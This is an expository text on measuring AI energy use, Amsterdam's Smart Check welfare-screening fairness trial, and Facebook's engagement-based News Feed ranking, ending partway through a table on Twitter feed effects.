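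The system boundary determines which equipment an energy measurement covers. A narrow boundary includes only the processors while they are working on queries. A wider one adds the rest of the server, idle machines kept ready in case demand rises, and the building's cooling and power supply. An even wider one would also include training, the network and the user's device.

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) shows how much the measurement boundary matters. Google estimated that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. With a narrower boundary, like those used in other studies, the estimate was 0.10 watt-hours, which Google could also have reported truthfully.

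The Software Carbon Intensity formula makes these choices explicit. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, developed it, and ISO adopted it as an international standard in 2024:

SCI = (E × I + M) / R

E is the electricity that the software uses, in kilowatt-hours. I is the carbon intensity of that electricity, in grams of carbon dioxide (or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases) per kilowatt-hour. M is the embodied emissions, meaning the software's share of the emissions from making and disposing of the hardware. R is the unit of use, such as the number of queries.

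Suppose a service uses 300 kilowatt-hours to answer a million queries, its grid emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, and its share of the hardware emissions is 30 kilograms. The electricity adds 120 kilograms, so the total is 150 kilograms, or 0.15 grams per query. If the company moves the service to a grid that emits 100 grams per kilowatt-hour, the score falls to 0.06 grams, although the service uses just as much electricity. The move helps the climate if the cleaner grid has power to spare, but it doesn't help a town whose grid is already short of capacity.

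The formula also gives a rate, which can improve because usage grows. If the same servers answer more queries, each query accounts for a smaller share of M, so the score falls even as total emissions rise.

### What companies and testers have published

Few AI companies have published an energy figure and explained how they calculated it. The table lists Google's two figures alongside one from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but did not explain what that covered. The other rows are estimates from outside the companies, collected in *Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025).

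| Model or service | Watt-hours per query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app, wide boundary | 0.24 | Company figure, median text prompt |
| Gemini app, narrow boundary | 0.10 | Company figure, median text prompt |
| ChatGPT | 0.34 | Company figure, average query |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About 0.3 | Outside estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 0.43 | Outside estimate |
| DeepSeek models | 0.5 to 2.25 | Outside estimate, depending on how the model is run |
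| o3 at its high setting (OpenAI) | Over 33 | Outside estimate, long prompt |

The highest figure is more than 300 times the lowest, but the two cover different workloads, so the ratio doesn't show how much more wasteful one company is. The o3 estimate is for a long prompt to a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. The Gemini figures are for a typical prompt, which is probably short. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also finds that public figures per query differ by more than a factor of ten, and warns that a single average hides the mix of short and long queries and how a company runs its servers.

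A median leaves out even more. If 99 prompts to a service use 0.24 watt-hours each and one long prompt uses 33, the median is 0.24, but the long prompt uses more energy than the other 99 together. Even a carefully measured median is therefore not enough to calculate the service's total consumption.

Independent tests are easier to repeat, but they count different equipment. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measured the energy per token of open models on two recent types of Nvidia hardware, counting only the graphics processors. It estimates that these processors account for 50 to 70 per cent of a data centre's energy, so a full figure would be roughly 1.4 to 2 times as high. The tests also ran the processors at a steady full load, which isn't always possible in a real service because demand falls at night. Testers can't measure closed models such as ChatGPT directly, because the hardware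 belongs to the company.

The paper that collected the outside estimates contains an error in converting energy per query to energy per token. It gives 0.3 watt-hours for a GPT-4o query of 500 tokens, which is 0.0006 watt-hours per token, but it reports 0.0003.

All the figures in the table are from 2025, and both the models and the way people use them have changed since. Many people now give AI agents tasks that run for hours, and one instruction can set off hundreds of calls to a model. Energy per query may soon be uninformative because queries vary so much in how much computation they require.

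### A service that halves energy per query and uses more energy

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot company settles on a unit and a boundary and requires average energy per query, including idle machines and cooling, to fall by half within a year, from 0.4 to 0.2 watt-hours. The engineers meet the target, but in the meantime the answers become faster, the service becomes cheaper, and the number of queries triples.

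| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per query | 0.4 watt-hours | 0.2 watt-hours |
| Queries per day | 100 million | 300 million |
| Total energy per day | 40 megawatt-hours | 60 megawatt-hours |

The company has met its requirement, but total energy use has risen by half. The team had relied on the domain assumption that the number of queries would less than double.

Economists call it a rebound effect when greater efficiency leads to more use, and a backfire when the extra use outweighs the saving. The table alone can't show that either has happened, because queries might have tripled without the improvement. In that case the old software would have used 120 megawatt-hours a day, so the improvement saved 60. If demand would otherwise have stayed at 100 million queries a day, the improvement added 20 megawatt-hours. The requirement reduced energy use if the less efficient service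 would have attracted more than 150 million queries a day, and increased it if the service would have attracted fewer.

An A/B test of the old and new versions could provide some evidence. It would miss customers who join because of a lower price, and new products that other companies build on the cheaper service, so it would probably underestimate the rebound.

### A cap, a limit per query or a duty to disclose

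The same company would get different verdicts under three versions of the requirement.

| Form | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Total cap | The service uses no more than 40 megawatt-hours a day. | Fails, at 60 |
| Limit per query | The average query uses no more than 0.2 watt-hours. | Passes |
| Disclosure | The company publishes its total energy, number of queries and system boundary each year. | Passes if it publishes them |

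The argument for a cap on total energy use is that environmental impact depends on the total. For example, a river that cools a data centre warms according to how much heat reaches it, regardless of the number of queries. A cap also avoids disputes about what counts as a query, and an inspector can check it with a meter, as long as the company can't move the work to a building outside the cap.

But a cap on one company can penalise an efficient service for attracting customers from a wasteful rival, even though the two companies together then use less energy. A cap could also block a use of AI that saves more elsewhere than it consumes, such as a crop forecast that actually reduces fertiliser use. The EU already caps the combined carbon emissions of its power stations through emissions trading, so a separate cap on AI services there would matter more for local grids, water and hardware than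 for carbon.

A limit on energy per query suits a development team better than a limit on total energy, because engineers can control the size of the model and the length of its answers but not the number of customers. They can check whether the model meets the limit before release by running it on a set of prompts. The set has to stay fixed, or the team could meet the limit by splitting one long answer into three short ones or by adding trivial queries to lower the average. The team also needs to set a minimum quality for the answers, since the answer that uses the least energy is often useless.

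Disclosure is the least demanding form for a company, and the other two forms depend on it because nobody can choose a sensible cap or limit without knowing current consumption. Public figures would also let customers and local authorities act without waiting for a regulator, which the Act's confidential documentation does not. However, a company can report a tenfold increase in consumption every year and still comply.

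The total cap expresses the environmental principle best of the three, because it is the only one that the service in the example fails. It would make more sense for a region or an industry than for a single product, with limits per query for the teams inside it. Even then, it would cover only the harm, since a company could meet any energy cap by switching its service off. Under the 2019 guidelines, AI should also benefit society and the environment.

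By August 2028, the Commission must report on progress with standards for the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models and assess whether further measures are needed, including binding ones. The review covers only development, so a company could halve the energy it uses to train its next model without reducing the 60 megawatt-hours a day.

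## Amsterdam's fairness requirement for welfare screening

Fairness has dozens of competing measures, unlike energy use, which engineers can measure in an agreed unit. When the City of Amsterdam required a new welfare screening system to be free of bias, it therefore first had to decide which kind of bias to measure. The city began designing the system, Smart Check, in 2019, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and stopped it that November.

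Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of an algorithm that produced risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Three news organisations later examined Smart Check with the city's help. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the technical analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the officials and their critics.

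### The aims and the model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass a suspicious application to investigators. The investigators may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. According to the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

Smart Check was supposed to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the purpose was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much assistance has to repay it. According to a projection in one city document, the system would spare up to 125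 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from each characteristic and sometimes from pairs of them, so staff could see what had raised a score. The system flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

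The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether it had been worth investigating. The city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had judged one group more harshly, the model could learn to do the same, even without data on nationality. This worry is realistic, given an audit of the Dutch student finance agency cited in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The agency's staff had picked students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as other students. Weerts adds that fraud and honest mistakes may get the same label, and people are more likely to make such mistakes if Dutch isn't their first language.

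### Who approved the system and who objected

The city carried out several assessments, including one on data protection and one on human rights. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, describes how employees handled flagged applications. One employee checked whether the application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

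The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, first heard about Amsterdam's plan to screen welfare applications with an algorithm in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer characteristics and drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the city should discontinue the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

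The city continued the project even though the council wanted it stopped. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* presents the project as an example of participation and credits the council with "valuable input", but does not mention that it wanted the project stopped. The city could act on advice about which characteristics to use, but had no obvious way to handle an objection to the whole system. The prototype interviews at the Dutch police had the same weakness. A bias test could not resolve the council's objection, because a system that burdened every group equally might still burden too many people for the sake of 3 per cent.

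### Four measures of fairness

Amsterdam already had a method for testing models in *The Fairness Handbook* (Muhammad, 2022), which was written for the city and sets out steps for finding and reducing bias, but someone still has to choose which measure of fairness to use.

The measures use four counts. True positives (TP) are flagged applications that warrant investigation, and false positives (FP) are those the model flags wrongly. True negatives (TN) are sound applications it does not flag, and false negatives (FN) are applications that warrant investigation but that it does not flag. The table gives the figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the city's original model.

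| Measure | What it compares between groups | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flags that are wrong | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags | FP / everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
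| False positive rate | Share of people with sound applications that the model flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by three of the measures, but against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Critics or defenders of the system could have chosen a measure that supported their position.

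The city chose the false positive share. It reasoned that the main harm was being investigated without cause, and that all groups should share this burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this measure gave too much weight to the efficiency of the predictions.

The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city only has to check the applications that the model flags. To calculate the false positive rate, the city would also need to know how many of the unflagged applications were sound. Weerts notes that fraud detection data usually contain labels only for people whom an agency has already checked, so nobody can estimate that rate reliably without further assumptions.

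### Why the measures cannot all be equal

A group's base rate is the share of its applications that warrant investigation. The table doesn't include it, but two of the measures are enough to work it out. If b is the base rate, then 1 − b is the share of sound applications, and

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − b)

For Dutch applicants, 1 − b is 13.70 / 25.86, or 0.53, so the base rate is about 47 per cent. For non-Dutch applicants, it is 17.68 / 43.88, or 0.40, so the base rate is about 60 per cent. Caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the beneficiary population, so the sample must have contained far more suspicious cases than usual, and these rates are not estimates of how many people in Amsterdam make errors. The rates also depend on human labels, so part of the difference between them may be due to bias.

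The formula shows that if two groups have different base rates and the model makes any false positives, the groups can't have both the same false positive share and the same false positive rate, so the city had to choose between them. If the city had met its requirement exactly, with a false positive share of 13.70 per cent in both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 26 per cent for Dutch applicants and 34 per cent for non-Dutch ones. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who weren't Dutch would have been more likely to be flagged.

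The other three measures don't conflict in this way. The false positive share is the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, so if those two are equal across groups, the false positive share is too.

The city's choice of the false positive share may also have fit the law poorly. Dutch and European law on indirect discrimination compares people in comparable situations. Weerts reports that measures which first sort people by a relevant characteristic generally come closest to this test, if set up properly. The false positive rate is such a measure, because it compares only people whose applications are sound. The false positive share counts everyone in the group, so a group with more faulty applications can have the same share as another even though its members with sound applications are wrongly flagged more often.

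No fairness measure settles the legal question on its own, because a court also considers whether the aim is legitimate and whether a less harmful method would achieve it. Software developers sometimes use an American rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of another's, but Weerts points out that the rule has no legal standing in the Netherlands.

### Does one improvement always cost another?

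Lighthouse Reports makes the stronger claim that reducing bias on one measure "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". The algebra above doesn't support this, because it shows only that the gaps can't all be zero. They can still all get smaller. If a better model made half as many false positives and half as many false negatives in each group, with the same base rates, the gaps in both error rates would halve.

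| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | Original model | Half as many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 15.6 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 1.1 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |

All four gaps shrink, so the trade-off that Lighthouse Reports describes doesn't always rule out progress. It holds when a team adjusts a model without making it more accurate, and it occurred in Amsterdam, where the gap in the false discovery rate grew after the city's correction.

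The difference affects where a team should spend its effort. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, an article from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a study that the researcher Goedhart completed at the City of Amsterdam in October 2020. Goedhart concluded that fairness formulas don't always achieve their intended effect and that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the data. Amsterdam therefore had some warning, more than two years before the pilot, that correcting the algorithm might not make up for doubtful labels.

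### Correcting the model by reweighting

The city first tested the model in what it called a pre-pilot, on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

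The team also ran the same test on the caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a decision. The caseworkers were biased the other way, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct the bias by nationality, the team reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western cases had been worth investigating, and the rest were sound. The team could give a weight of 1.25 to each of the 40 Western cases worth investigating and the 40 sound non-Western cases, and a weight of 0.83 to each of the other cases. Both groups would then have the equivalent of 50 cases worth investigating and 50 sound ones, so the data would no longer link nationality to errors.

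This worked at first, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny.

But reweighting removes a difference between groups without showing where it came from. If caseworkers had judged non-Western applicants too harshly, the correction made sense. If those applicants had made more errors, perhaps because the forms were harder for them, the correction made the model less accurate without fixing the cause of the errors. Weerts makes this criticism of bias correction in general. When the labels are suspect, nobody can tell from the data which individuals an agency judged wrongly, so equal error rates may still protect the wrong people.

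A correction for one group can also harm another. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened the gap. The city hadn't noticed because its bias analysis didn't cover whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants as a whole but unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that the city would struggle to detect this.

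### What happened in the live pilot

The pilot came closer to validating the system in real use. The city ran all incoming applications, nearly 1,600, through the reweighted model, and a flag could now lead to an investigation.

Investigations mostly increased, although the city had built the system to reduce them. The model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and it was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The bias by nationality had also returned, but in the opposite direction.

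| Stage | Nationality with more wrongful flags | Sex with more wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, pre-pilot | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Nearly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city's government, told the council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias.

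The pilot measured wrongful investigations of real people, which are closer to an outcome than an accuracy score on old cases. But the published results don't show how many people stayed out of debt, the outcome the city cared about most. Even if the pilot had met its targets for flags and bias, the city would still have had to follow applicants long enough to see whether fewer of them had to repay money.

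The sources also give conflicting dates. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, while the Algorithm Register lists April to July and an end date of September. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports writes that the city shelved the project in autumn 2024, "nearly a year" after the reporting began. The reporters filed their records request in January 2023, so 2024 is probably a mistake for 2023.

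More importantly, the sources disagree about the role of people in the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the pilot had no control group, and some of the increase in investigations could have come from a change in who was applying.

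The journalists' analysis also has limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran their tests itself and returned only totals. It couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and the overall pattern was the same.

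### What the threshold explains

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low for real applicants, and a short calculation shows how far off it may have been. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating. Suppose the figure was exactly half, that a score of 0.56 accurately meant a 56 per cent chance in those data, and that only 7 per cent of live applications were worth investigating. (That is the share caseworkers flagged, and the true figure is unknown.) The odds for an application that scored 0.56 would then be

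(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

which is a chance of about 9 per cent. The model would have sent many people to investigators on very weak grounds. To get back to a 56 per cent chance, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94.

This would account for much of the increase in investigations and wrongful flags, and it is easy to fix, but it doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. A higher threshold would have reduced wrongful flags in every group, but it might have either narrowed or widened the gaps between groups.

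The reversal has at least three possible explanations, and the published evidence isn't enough to choose between them. One is that the city overcorrected. If nationality was less closely linked to errors among the 2023 applicants than in the old cases, reweighting would have pushed the model too far in favour of non-Dutch applicants. But this doesn't easily explain the reversal for women and men, because the city never reweighted for sex.

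The fault could instead lie with the human judgements. In the pilot, an employee decided whether each flag was justified. The model's new biases matched the ones the city had found in its caseworkers. If staff more readily cleared women and Dutch nationals after looking into their cases, that would explain the match, and the test would partly have measured the staff's bias.

The third possibility is that the gap arose by chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men. A risk 22 per cent higher for women would mean about 98 wrongful flags against 80 for men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in seven. If the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, a gap of 22 per cent or more would arise by chance in only about one pilot in thirty. At the 10 per cent rate, the city would have needed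 about 6,400 applications to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 22 per cent gap.

The city had chosen a measure of bias, but neither Lighthouse Reports nor Pulitzer Center mentions a maximum gap or a minimum number of applications. Without these limits, the requirement lacked a complete acceptance criterion, and officials had to decide after seeing the results how much bias was too much. To give an example with invented limits, a complete requirement might have allowed a gap of at most two percentage points in false positive share between any two listed groups, over at least 6,400 applications, with no increase in investigations. The city could have run the new screening alongside the old one until it had enough data, without acting on flags that came only from the model.

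### Three lessons from the same failure

One reading is that the process worked and that ending the project was a proper result of the test. The city tested its system on real cases, published its methods, found that the system had missed its aims and stopped after a few months. By its own estimate, it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. On this reading, Amsterdam did well compared with the childcare benefits scandal, which lasted six years, and with France's social security agency, which told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its own risk model for bias.

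But the Participation Council had called for this result 20 months earlier, before the city had used the system on any applicants. The city's elected council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, wondered what else the money could have paid for, such as more staff to talk to people in person.

Others think better engineering could have saved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. At the pilot's pace, that would have been long enough to collect roughly the 6,400 applications in the calculation above, so his request wasn't unreasonable. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, since nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to a process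 that its own analysis had found to be biased.

This argument is strong, and more time would have fixed the threshold and reduced the role of chance. But the labels would still have come from the same caseworkers, and the mistakes made in further trial and error would have fallen on welfare applicants, whose representatives had already said no.

The third view is that nobody should automate this task. Amnesty International (2023) argues that practice shows it is virtually impossible to develop algorithmic systems free of bias or discrimination. That is probably true, but caseworkers aren't free of bias either, so bias alone isn't a reason to prefer them. The better arguments for this view don't depend on bias. De Zwart questions whether a city may use data about people's past to judge what they will do. Henk Kroon, who helps benefit recipients, fears that officials will "hide themselves behind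 digital walls", which makes errors harder to correct. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which discusses Smart Check, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and didn't change their basic rejection of it.

De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied, and Weerts uses a similar system as an example. The fairness requirement depends on the system's purpose. Here, a false positive would waste some of an official's time and perhaps result in a useless letter, while a false negative would leave a person without money they were owed. The team would therefore want equal false negative rates across groups, and the council's complaint about proportionality would be much weaker.

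The pilot can't settle the dispute between the second and third views. The model's failure doesn't show that a better model would also fail, and even if it had succeeded, that wouldn't have shown that the city was entitled to use it. The pilot does support the decision to stop, because the city had argued that the system would be fairer and more effective than caseworkers, and after the pilot it lacked good evidence for either claim.

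### Dutch policy since the pilot

Amsterdam gave up this use of AI but not AI in general. In October 2023, a few weeks before the pilot ended, the city government acknowledged the risk of biased algorithms but opposed a ban (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). In March 2025, Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser for the city, said of using AI to assess welfare applications, "Niente, zero, nada." The Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains the pre-pilot claim that the model assesses applications better than staff do.

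National policy still allows automated risk selection. In October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority advised that public bodies don't need a special law to use it if the consequences for a person begin only after meaningful human intervention. They must also investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and check for discrimination periodically afterwards. EU law will add a duty to look for bias in high-risk systems.

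Practice seems to lag behind this advice. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, surveyed 86 public service bodies and held group discussions with 11. The organisations generally had not explicitly considered the risk of discrimination when they developed and managed their tools. All 11 reviewed their tools periodically in some way, but some checked only whether the tool worked technically. The researchers received 36 complete responses and call their findings indicative.

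Practice looked better in Weerts's interviews with 14 data professionals. All of them checked whether their systems selected some groups more often than others, and compared error rates where they could. However, people who agree to an interview about discrimination may well be more careful than their colleagues. Several said developers shouldn't decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable, but that organisations sometimes left the decision to them anyway. More than 30 organisations are now drafting a Dutch technical agreement on how to test profiling algorithms for discrimination.

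In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the council, Groot Wassink announced the most useful follow-up, a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by caseworkers' suspicion. Random checks reveal how often people whom nobody suspected have made errors, so they could show whether caseworkers suspect some groups too readily. They would also supply the unbiased labels that Smart Check lacked. The city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

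## Social media ranking and societal well-being

Before trying Smart Check on applicants, Amsterdam wrote down what the system had to achieve. Social media teams more often use outcome-driven development, with a target such as comments per user. In January 2018, Facebook applied this approach to a social goal when it changed how it ordered the News Feed, each user's personal stream of posts. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being.

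### Thirty points for a comment

Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, told users in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher, which would leave less room for publishers and businesses. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

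The company also had a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents.

A goal like well-being can't rank posts by itself. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* makes the same point about the goal of entertaining users, which doesn't determine which post to show to whom at a given moment. Facebook therefore needed a proxy, which it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) and calculated with a point system.

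| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points with multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that reactions, including the angry face, earned five times as many points as a like because Facebook took them as a sign of greater emotional impact.

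An exchange earned the same points whether or not it was friendly. In 2018, a BuzzFeed list of things white people supposedly say drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all the comments counted as significant, they would have been worth as much as 480,000 likes before the multipliers.

Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to an internal document described by KEYT. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and Facebook used their answers to adjust the weights for different relationships. But the questions were about the people taking part in an exchange, and an argument under a news story also affects people who only read it.

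### Angrier posts and a protected metric

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that time on the platform had fallen, as Zuckerberg predicted. But the decline in comments had slowed, and the number of daily users had mostly improved. One memo reported that users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

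Other internal findings were much worse. In repeated surveys that summer, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had dropped. Company researchers concluded that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were especially common among reshares, which the new ranking favoured. They also heard from political parties in several countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative, and Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

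These documents are good evidence that publishers and parties changed what they posted, because several of them described the same incentive. They are weaker evidence of how much angrier Facebook became, because the Polish figure is one team's estimate and publishers who had lost traffic had a reason to complain. About 14 months after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found that divisive topics and angry reactions dominated many pages, but Nieman Lab noted that such content might have risen even if the algorithm had not promoted it. Hagey and Horwitz don't describe any test in which Facebook measured users' well-being directly, although well-being was the stated purpose of the change.

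Facebook's data scientists proposed several fixes. One was to remove a boost for posts predicted to draw comments or shares as they passed down a long chain of reshares. Early tests on civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. When the integrity team proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to an internal memo, said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

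The company rejected the broader accusation. A spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way. The company maintained, in a statement quoted by Fox Business, that meaningful engagement with friends and family is better for well-being than the alternative. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the criticism that the points also rewarded arguments between strangers.

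### Targets, guardrails and comparison groups

Companies that run many A/B tests usually agree on an overall evaluation criterion, a single measure used to decide which version wins. It is often a weighted sum of several other measures, as MSI was. They also set guardrail metrics, which a new version must not worsen by more than a stated amount. A team that wants more comments might accept a new ranking only if complaints rise by less than 1 per cent and the app doesn't slow down.

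The same result can lead to opposite decisions, depending on whether a metric is a target or a guardrail. In an invented example, removing the reshare boost cuts the spread of false posts by 10 per cent and MSI by 1 per cent. A team whose target is MSI would reject the change, but a team whose target is less false content, with a guardrail that allows MSI to fall by up to 2 per cent, would launch it. By 2020, MSI, which had started as a stand-in for well-being, had become a metric that other improvements were not allowed to lower.

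Many A/B tests last only a few weeks, but people can take months to adjust to a new ranking. Some teams therefore withhold changes from a small random group of users for much longer. Comparing this group with everyone else shows the combined effect of many small launches, including effects that appear late.

A comparison group would still have missed much of what went wrong at Facebook. If 1 per cent of users had kept the old ranking, they would have seen posts that publishers had written to suit the other 99 per cent. A Polish party would have posted the same attacks to both groups. The groups would then have differed little in anger, even if the change had made everybody angrier. To detect this, a company could introduce a ranking in some countries months before others and compare the countries, though there are far fewer countries to compare than users.

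### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The News Feed shows two ways this can happen.

It can happen even if nobody changes their behaviour, because ranking by a proxy selects the posts where the proxy is most misleading. Suppose every comment is either friendly or angry, and the numbers of each vary independently from post to post. For a post with *x* more comments than average, the best straight-line estimate of the extra friendly comments is

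x × σ_F² / (σ_F² + σ_A²)

where σ_F² is the variance of friendly comments between posts (a measure of how widely their number varies) and σ_A² is the variance of angry ones. If most posts attract a similar number of friendly comments but a few start huge arguments, σ_A² is the larger of the two. If it is three times as large, a post with 100 more comments than average has about 25 extra friendly comments and 75 extra angry ones. Comments would still be a sign of friendly conversation, but ranking by them would mostly fill the feed with arguments.

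The proxy then gets worse as authors learn what it rewards. Facebook had foreseen a crude form of this, and Mosseri's announcement promised to keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting. But a harsh attack on a political opponent can draw comments without asking for them. BuzzFeed's chief executive told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

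Facebook could have reduced the problem by changing the weights, for example by counting angry reactions as zero or giving less weight to comments between strangers. But authors would have adapted to the new weights too, so the team would have had to keep checking the proxy against a measure it did not use to rank posts, such as a survey of well-being.

### What an engagement ranking selects

Outside researchers can't easily test Facebook's formula, but they have compared the feed on Twitter, now X, with what its users say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants answered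 questions about each tweet and couldn't tell from the order which feed it came from.

The researchers report differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers vary. A difference of 0.1 SD is small, enough to move someone in the middle of a group of 100 people past about four others.

| Compared with the chronological feed | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
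| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 SD |
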